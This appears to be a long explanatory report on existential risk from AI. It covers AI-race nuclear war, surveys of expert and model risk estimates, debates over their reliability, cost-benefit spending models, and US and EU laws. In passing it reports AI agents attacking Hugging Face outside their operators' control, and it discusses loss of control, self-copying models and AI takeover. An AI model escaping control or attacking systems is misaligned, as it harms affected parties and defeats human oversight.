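Rendall and colleagues put more hope in shared safety research. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share methods that prevent this. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research would not settle who was ahead or protect anybody's missiles, but it could make the race less dangerous even if governments failed to stop it.

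### Would such a war be existential?

Humanity could recover from a nuclear war between the United States and China, even if it were the worst event in history. RAND's team judged that some people would probably survive the launch of every warhead in the world. Rendall and colleagues explain how an AI race could cause a nuclear war, but they do not try to show that the war would end humanity or that survivors could never rebuild. On that evidence, such a war would be a global catastrophe with an unknown chance of becoming an existential one.

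After a war from which civilisation could recover, later generations would inherit a poorer and more damaged world, perhaps for centuries, but they could still have a long future. They would lose most of that future if civilisation never recovered, and all of it if nobody survived.

The number of deaths in a war is a poor guide to whether it would be an existential catastrophe. A country whose AI could disarm all its rivals might win quickly with few casualties, then rule the world permanently. That would be an existential catastrophe if its rule ruined humanity's prospects, while a war that killed a billion people might not be. Governments at war might also hand more control to AI systems they had not properly tested. The lasting harm in these cases would come from the lock-in of one country's rule or from loss of control over AI, and the war would have made it more likely.

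A war could also reduce the risk from AI. If fighting destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, it might delay superintelligence by years and give researchers more time to make it safe. Counting on this would be reckless, because the survivors might trust one another less and start racing again as soon as they could.

Even a danger that humanity would nearly always recover from becomes serious if it keeps recurring. Rendall and colleagues call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and that one such war in fifty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Within a century, the chance of at least one war would be 63%, and the chance of permanent ruin about 2%. If nothing changed, the chance of ruin would reach 50% after about 3,500 years, a tiny part of the billion years in Bostrom's calculation. These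 figures are invented, and people might well abandon the weapons after the first war. But on these assumptions, getting through the AI race without a war would protect distant generations only if it also led to a lasting reduction in the yearly risk.

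## How likely do experts think these outcomes are, and can policy rest on their estimates?

Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from the frequency of past ones, so every estimate relies on judgement. Typical estimates range from well below 1% to about 50%, depending on who is asked and the exact question.

### National security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, typically for about ten years, and they included retired generals and former White House officials. Asked for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included hostile misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons. Disinformation came next with 51%, and 39% chose people gradually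 handing over decisions to AI.

The median respondent to the survey gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But respondents were deeply split, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15% to 75% and clustering towards the two ends.

It is also unclear what the respondents were predicting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the scenario on their summary page as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which would be close to a permanent loss, but their full account of the finding omits those words. A respondent who pictured an agent escaping human control for a week could reasonably give a high estimate without expecting lasting harm. The summary page also reports that 33% of respondents expected the scenario, but 33% was the median estimate.

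Respondents thought mass death was much less likely. Among them, 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40% gave at least 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

These answers are consistent only if most respondents expect humanity to survive a loss of control. Someone who gives a 33% chance of losing control and a 1% chance of extinction must think that a loss of control has at most about a 1 in 33 chance of killing everyone. The two medians may come from different people, so this calculation only roughly indicates what any respondent believes. But it suggests that the 33% figure, the one most likely to reach a headline, is a poor guide to how likely respondents think extinction is.

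The survey then asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Among the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and the limit, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range, and 39% in a lower one.

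IST's headline figure of 61% combines respondents who put the risk above their limit with those who put it in the same range as their limit. Since respondents chose ranges such as 1% to 5%, some of the second group may have thought the risk slightly below their limit. The report's foreword attributes the result to "a majority of respondents", but the figure represents 34 of 56 people, or 31% of the full sample. Still, 25 people with this background think society is running a bigger risk than it should, which is remarkable.

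The sample is the survey's main weakness. IST sent 350 invitations, first through its professional networks and then through participants' suggestions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably brought in too many people who already saw AI as an important policy issue. Inviting more people in the same way would not have removed this bias, although the foreword presents the sample size as a guard against it. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The 111 respondents may have answered sincerely, but their answers can't be taken as the views of American officials in general.

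The timing probably had the opposite effect. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so respondents had not heard about the year's clearest example of AI systems acting outside their operators' control.

### AI researchers

Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a talk at Harvard gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% to nearly the same question.

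The researchers' figure comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. To try to avoid this problem, they wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had recently published at any of six leading AI venues, described the topic only vaguely and offered $50. Of the people they contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

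| What would cause it | By when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | No limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | No limit | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The bottom row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so it cannot be more likely than ruin from AI advances of any kind. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The three groups were random samples of the same population, so a difference this large suggests that many people were not reporting a fixed belief.

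Other questions produced even stranger gaps. Researchers saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect machines that could do every occupation until 2116. In a separate experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events.

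In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that researchers who answered 5% meant a tiny probability. A person who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had presumably come across other rare events, yet their answers were similar to the others' or slightly higher.

According to the same page, respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not arise because worried people were more willing to take part. A different survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments worried people, or because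 people who were already worried were more inclined to learn about them.

The survey cannot show how many researchers expect literal extinction, because its question also covers a permanent dictatorship or takeover by AI that leaves people severely disempowered. This range of outcomes is fairly close to Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, but AI Impacts warns that calling the answers a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

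### Forecasting tournaments

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at prediction. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore brought together 169 people, some experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who had predicted events such as elections and wars with unusual accuracy. The participants debated and tried to persuade one another.

For all causes combined, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. For AI alone, experts gave 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.38%.

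A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions a panel of experts repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the May and June 2026 round, in which LEAP asked about the same scale of catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers for a catastrophe caused by AI.

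| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is faster, the estimated risk is five times as high over the longer periods and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

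The difference between LEAP's 10% and the 12% from 2022 doesn't mean that experts had become calmer, because the panels contain different people and the 10% applies only if progress is rapid. Comparisons with IST's survey need even more care, because its threshold for a catastrophe is 10 million deaths, while a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people.

Some individual estimates are far higher than these medians. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Most of IST's respondents gave less than a tenth of that probability for a period five times as long. Hubinger has seen evidence from inside a leading developer that most forecasters have not. But people who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to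 choose jobs in AI safety, so their estimates would be high even without evidence from their work.

### What 241 language models answered

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk reported asking 241 language models from 33 developers the question AI researchers had been asked, word for word. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

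The agreement among the 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent sources would be, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included the researchers' survey, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train their models in how to discuss controversial subjects.

Combining many judgements helps when people make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical member's. But averaging does not remove a mistake that all the models picked up from the same articles.

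Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from about 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive. Simple copying does not obviously explain this pattern. The more expensive models might assess the danger better, or they might have learned more from writing by people who worry about it. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, and Kauk does not treat the models' answers as independent judgements.

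The models' answers also gave loss of control as the most likely cause 88% of the time, and almost never gave malicious use. IST's practitioners ranked hostile misuse first, but they were asked about threats to the United States, most of which would leave humanity intact.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities like these. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no set of similar past events (a "reference class") from which to calculate the risk of extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike without waiting for one because they have a well-tested theory of how asteroids move, but nobody has a tested theory of how the goals and abilities of future AI will develop.

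That leaves personal judgement. People trust weather forecasters because they can check how often it rained when the forecast was 70%, but no one has a track record of predicting extinction. Waiting will not produce one either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The first estimate implies about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second a 99.9% chance. Ten such years would therefore hardly favour one forecaster over the other, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be no one left to check the forecasts.

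The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested whether accuracy on short-run questions can show whose long-run estimates to trust. It used the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. More importantly, forecasters' short-run accuracy was not meaningfully related to how worried they were about extinction, so the test gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%.

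Both superforecasters and experts consistently underestimated AI progress by a large margin. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it reached that level that month.

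Forecasts of when AI will solve harder mathematical problems seem to have moved earlier since then. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help solve one, by 2040.

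If faster AI progress is more dangerous, as LEAP's experts believe, then forecasters who underestimated its speed have a reason to raise their older estimates of catastrophic risk somewhat. But predicting when AI will pass a mathematics test is different from predicting whether an attacker will use it, whether defences will fail and whether the survivors will recover, so forecasters who misjudged the speed of AI could still be right about how hard it is to kill everyone.

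Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that nobody should treat 5% or 10% as a measurement. It doesn't follow that governments should treat the risk as zero. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that doubts about an analysis belong in the final probability, and that they can raise it when the analysis gives a very small number. Suppose that a study puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study contains a serious error, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about

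1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten thousand times higher than the study's own figure. Almost all the remaining danger comes from the possibility that the reassuring study is wrong.

This reply counts against certainty that AI poses no existential danger, but also against very high estimates. If an argument implies a 40% risk, and there is an even chance that the argument is mistaken and the true risk is 0.1%, the overall figure falls to about 20%. Allowing for mistaken arguments therefore moves both very low and very high estimates towards the middle, but a government cannot use it to work out whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Nor does it justify assigning a 1 in 100 chance to every frightening scenario.

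AI Impacts adds that policymakers cannot avoid guessing, because every policy is a bet on how the future will go. A government that lets companies train ever more capable systems without restriction is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. It may never write down a number, but its choice would be hard to defend if the true risk were 20%. A government that bans those systems also relies on an estimate of the risk, and on a judgement about what it gives up.

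Kapoor and Narayanan favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of possible risks, and oppose restricting AI development based on probabilities that nobody can justify. This is sensible for a measure such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, which is useful whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 10%. It is less helpful for an expensive measure that would be justified only if the risk were near the top of that range, because refusing to estimate the risk then amounts to deciding against the measure, at least until someone produces better evidence.

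Policy can therefore rest on these estimates only when it does not need them to be precise. They show that many informed people do not consider the danger negligible, and that evidence about it would be worth paying for. They cannot support a rule that takes effect at a 5% risk of extinction, because rewording the question can change the answer by more than that. Even an agreed figure would not settle how much to spend on prevention, because a high risk that continues for centuries can make prevention less valuable, as Thorstad's model shows.

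### What would make the estimates better

The easiest improvement would be to ask clearer questions. Researchers could ask separately whether AI will escape its operators' control, whether people will regain control within a year, and whether they will ever regain it. They could then ask how many people would die in each case. Respondents who disagree about extinction might turn out to disagree only about the chance of regaining control.

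Clear forecasting questions are hard to write. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked participants how a tripling in the speed of AI progress would affect the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The researchers had worked with forecasting specialists to define the tripling, but they still found signs that some participants had understood it differently.

LEAP's figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030 is easy to misread. Panellists were asked to predict how other members would later vote, so 23% was the share of the panel that the average expert expected to say progress had been rapid. After critics objected, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording of its report, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains. Anyone who had multiplied 23% by the risk in the rapid-progress scenario would have treated an expected share of votes as the probability of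 that scenario.

Questions with conditions attached are useful even so, because people can revise the answer as events unfold. On LEAP's figures, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and slow progress the rest, should put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at roughly

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If the chance of rapid progress rises to 75%, the estimated risk doubles to 8%. This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs and ignores intermediate speeds of progress, but it shows how forecasters could use news about AI's abilities to update a risk estimate without starting again.

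Forecasters also need more predictions they can check soon. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* recorded predictions of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians between three and four hours. Scoring many such predictions would show who forecasts AI progress well, though the tournament's results give reason not to assume that the same people forecast extinction well.

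Predictions about damage would be closer to the subject. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance of such an event by 2031. If several happened, investigators could learn how often defences failed, how quickly people recovered, and whether governments responded to a warning. Government response is one of the points LEAP's forecasters disagreed on.

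Better information would probably do more to resolve disagreements about existential risk than further argument about values. *Why They Disagree* compared the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast and found that their disputes about this risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI gradually improves, while Yampolskiy thinks a single uncorrected failure could be final. Tests of whether organisations can detect, stop and repair failures by increasingly capable systems would bear directly on that disagreement.

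*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two groups. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They counted a collapse as existential only if it kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years, so a permanent AI dictatorship over a large and prosperous population would not have counted.

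The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected even one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap between their estimates by only about one percentage point out of twenty. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen later, once AI was far more capable. Evidence from the next few years can improve these estimates, but governments will probably have to decide what to do about advanced AI before the experts agree.

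## Must governments value distant generations to act on these risks?

Governments often spend money to reduce people's risk of dying. When officials decide whether to require a new safety feature in cars, they compare its cost with the number of lives it is likely to save, and people born centuries from now hardly figure in the calculation. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the same method would justify spending far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations did not matter.

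The method needs a price for reducing the risk of death. Officials estimate it from what people pay for products such as smoke alarms, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million for one expected additional death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

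### How the sum works

As an illustration, suppose that a programme lowers the risk of death by one in a thousand for each of 340 million Americans. At $10 million per statistical life, the programme is worth

340 million × 1/1,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

That is the value of 340,000 lives saved on average. As in Bostrom's sum, the programme would most likely make no difference to anybody.

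A programme could achieve this reduction if it were certain to cut a 1% risk by a tenth. In the table, a successful programme still cuts the risk by a tenth, but the size of the risk and the chance of success vary.

| Risk of death without the programme | Certain to work | 50% chance of working | 10% chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $340 billion |
| 0.1% | $340 billion | $170 billion | $34 billion |
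| 0.01% | $34 billion | $17 billion | $3.4 billion |

The top left figure is a thousand times the bottom right one. Two officials could disagree by that much even if they put the same value on a life and both ignored everyone not yet born. Much of the argument over spending is therefore about how large the danger is and how well the remedies work, which moral philosophy will not settle.

### What Shulman and Thornley propose to buy

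Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a stricter definition than most writers use. They combine Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

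This slightly overstates the danger to life. Shulman and Thornley count all of Ord's 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI as mass death, but such a catastrophe could also be a permanent takeover that leaves most people alive. If half of that risk came from catastrophes that killed few people, the 1% would fall to about 0.7%.

The measures they recommend would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of that would go toward reducing biological risks, including through prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network to search waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion. They then calculate as follows, using cautious figures throughout.

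1. The measures lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
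6. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

The benefit to living Americans therefore exceeds the cost. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the total benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The calculation depends mostly on its first step. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgement, and the cautious version of the calculation leaves little room for error. If the measures reduced the risk by only 0.07 percentage points, the benefit to living Americans would be about $360 billion, less than the $400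 billion cost.

The AI measures alone are easier to justify because they cost so little. On the same cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending for living Americans if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound is a reduction of 1 in 100,000 for each billion dollars. If that is right and later billions do as much good as the first, $10 billion would lower the chance by at least 1 in 10,000, about five times the reduction needed.

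Some critics reject the whole method. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about whether a court could stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, discusses a calculation by the judge Richard Posner. Posner thought people might demand much less compensation per unit of risk when the risk was tiny, so he valued each life at only $50,000 and reached a total of $600 trillion for everyone. The article objects that scaling up from one person to the whole species makes no sense.

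The objection has some force. People who buy a smoke alarm expect the world to carry on if they die, so their purchases don't show what they would pay to stop everyone dying together. But they might well pay more, since most people care about their children and friends, and even from a purely selfish point of view, dying is no better if everyone else dies too. Posner's price of $50,000 per life matters more, because it reduces the $3.4 trillion in the example to $17 billion. However, Posner meant that price for minute risks, and a 1% risk over a decade is larger than most of the risks from which officials derive their usual figure.

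### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley assess whether a particular list of measures is worth its price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones instead asks how much a country should spend if it can choose any amount. He starts with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

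The model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption and safety. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses how much to spend on safety so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption c, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x on safety, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Each extra dollar taken from consumption reduces satisfaction by more than the one before, so the sacrifice grows faster than the spending. Spending lowers the risk quickly at first and then more slowly, and some risk remains no matter how much is spent.

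| Assumption | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
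| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

In the main case, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, this would be about $4.6 trillion a year. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

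Jones gives a rough test for when spending nothing is best, which is when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what a person would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main case this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is clearly worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, it comes to 0.3, and even the first dollar is better spent on something else.

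The model is useful for showing which assumptions matter, but its headline percentage is unreliable because it depends on ξ, which nobody has data on. In Jones's main case, spending a year's US GDP, about $29 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by 0.1 percentage points, nearly thirty times as much per dollar, though their estimate covers several dangers combined. A government could reasonably fund the cheapest and most promising work first and see what it achieves. In any case, it would be hard to find enough competent people to use $4.6 trillion a year.

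Jones also takes the development of AI as given, so the model cannot compare spending on safety with building AI more slowly. In an earlier paper, Jones considered whether to develop AI at all and found that people might rationally accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI would also help them live longer.

### What later generations add

That earlier result shows one way the interests of living people and later generations can conflict. A 70-year-old with cancer may have only a few years to wait for a cure and might accept some risk to everyone to get it sooner. People born in 2200 would lose little if the cure arrived in 2050 instead of 2040, but they would never be born if humanity died out first. Counting their interests strengthens the case for delay much more than the case for safety research, which living people have good reason to fund anyway.

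Whether a government values later generations also affects which disasters it tries hardest to prevent. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes. The first cuts 0.2 percentage points from the chance of a disaster that kills half of all people and from which the rest recover. The second cuts 0.05 points from the chance of extinction. For 340 million Americans, the first saves 340,000 lives on average and the second saves 170,000. But preventing extinction also protects everyone who would have lived later, so the second programme becomes the better choice once those people together count for more than today's population.

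Shulman and Thornley expect a similar shift in real budgets. A government that gave great weight to future people would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, so preventing nuclear war is an excellent way to save living people but a less efficient way to protect the distant future.

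The usual method is weakest on lock-in because the value of a statistical life puts a price only on deaths, so an irreversible but bloodless coup would count as almost no harm. Living people do value their freedom, and economists could try asking what they would pay to keep it. But most of the harm from a regime that lasted thousands of years would fall on people not yet born, so an analysis that counted only the living would leave most of it out.

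The effect of counting future people also depends on the size of the risk. When Jones added future people equal in number to the present population, optimal spending in the main case rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. A government that accepts the first figure has little need to count future people to justify acting. But the superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100, which implies a risk of about 0.05% per decade. At that level, Jones's rough test doesn't justify any spending for the sake of people alive today. If a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, as Jones assumes, the government would have to count future people numbering about three times today's population before any spending was justified.

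Shulman and Thornley nevertheless advise people who care about the far future not to press governments to go beyond ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is justified. Voters would throw out a government that accepted this reasoning, since it might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

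They also think such a government would gain little extra safety, because governments take the best measures first and each measure leaves less risk for the next to reduce. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. Halving the other as well cuts it by only another quarter of a point. The argument is good where the same measures protect both present and future people, as with AI safety research and disease detection. It is less convincing for lock-in, because a government that considers only expected deaths may never fund the best measures against it.

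For goods that mainly benefit the future, Shulman and Thornley suggest basing spending on what citizens would willingly pay. Their main example is refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. People's views on extinction seem open to persuasion. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

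### What laws and declarations name

Governments have made promises to future generations and have passed laws about catastrophic risks from AI, but mostly in separate documents.

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as all those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", which assumes that they will exist. Governments pledged in the declaration to manage the risks of new and emerging technologies, and they will review progress at the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration is an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024), and neither document is a treaty. The declaration does not mention AI, extinction or existential risk, but the pact warns in its second paragraph of "rising catastrophic and existential risks".

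The European Union's AI Act is binding and imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory text, lists many of the risks that worry people about extinction, including weapons, cyberattacks, failures of control and models that copy themselves. But the largest harm it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

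Developers can show that they comply with these duties by following a code of practice, which the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter call a voluntary tool. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must keep adding safeguards until each risk is acceptable. The developer makes the first judgement about what is "acceptable", and one that ignored future people could reach a different answer from one that counted them.

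California and New York define catastrophic risk using numerical thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. An earlier draft of the California bill set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

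| Document | Status in December 2026 | How it describes the harm | Does that description mention extinction? | Does it mention later generations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on Future Generations | Political pledge | Risks of new and emerging technologies | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | Explains a binding law | Effects on up to a whole city, field of activity or community | No | No |
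| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | No | No |

The state laws cover extinction because it would cause more than 50 deaths, but they put a disaster that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everybody. This makes the laws easier to apply, because nobody has to estimate the chance of extinction or agree on the value of the far future before a developer must act.

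The definition excludes some of the paths to permanent harm. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a gradual loss of human influence does not qualify. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover some of the ways leaders might use AI to entrench themselves. Both laws require developers to report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone would not count on that ground, even though this may be the last chance to stop the copies from spreading.

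The duties are mostly about information. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they protect unreleased weights, and report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law limits how capable a model may be. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before signing SB 53 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

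### Washington and the companies

States took the lead because Congress had not acted. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) said in March that their approach was created in the absence of federal legislation. One federal law, the 2022 act that added a definition of existential risk to the U.S. Code, does mention extinction, but it is about assessing such risks and does not restrict AI.

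President Trump has opposed much of the states' work and issued an executive order aimed at limiting their regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. His statements about the danger have varied. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while acknowledging that AI's bad elements needed careful management. This evidence suggests that he accepts some precautions but puts competition with China ahead of them.

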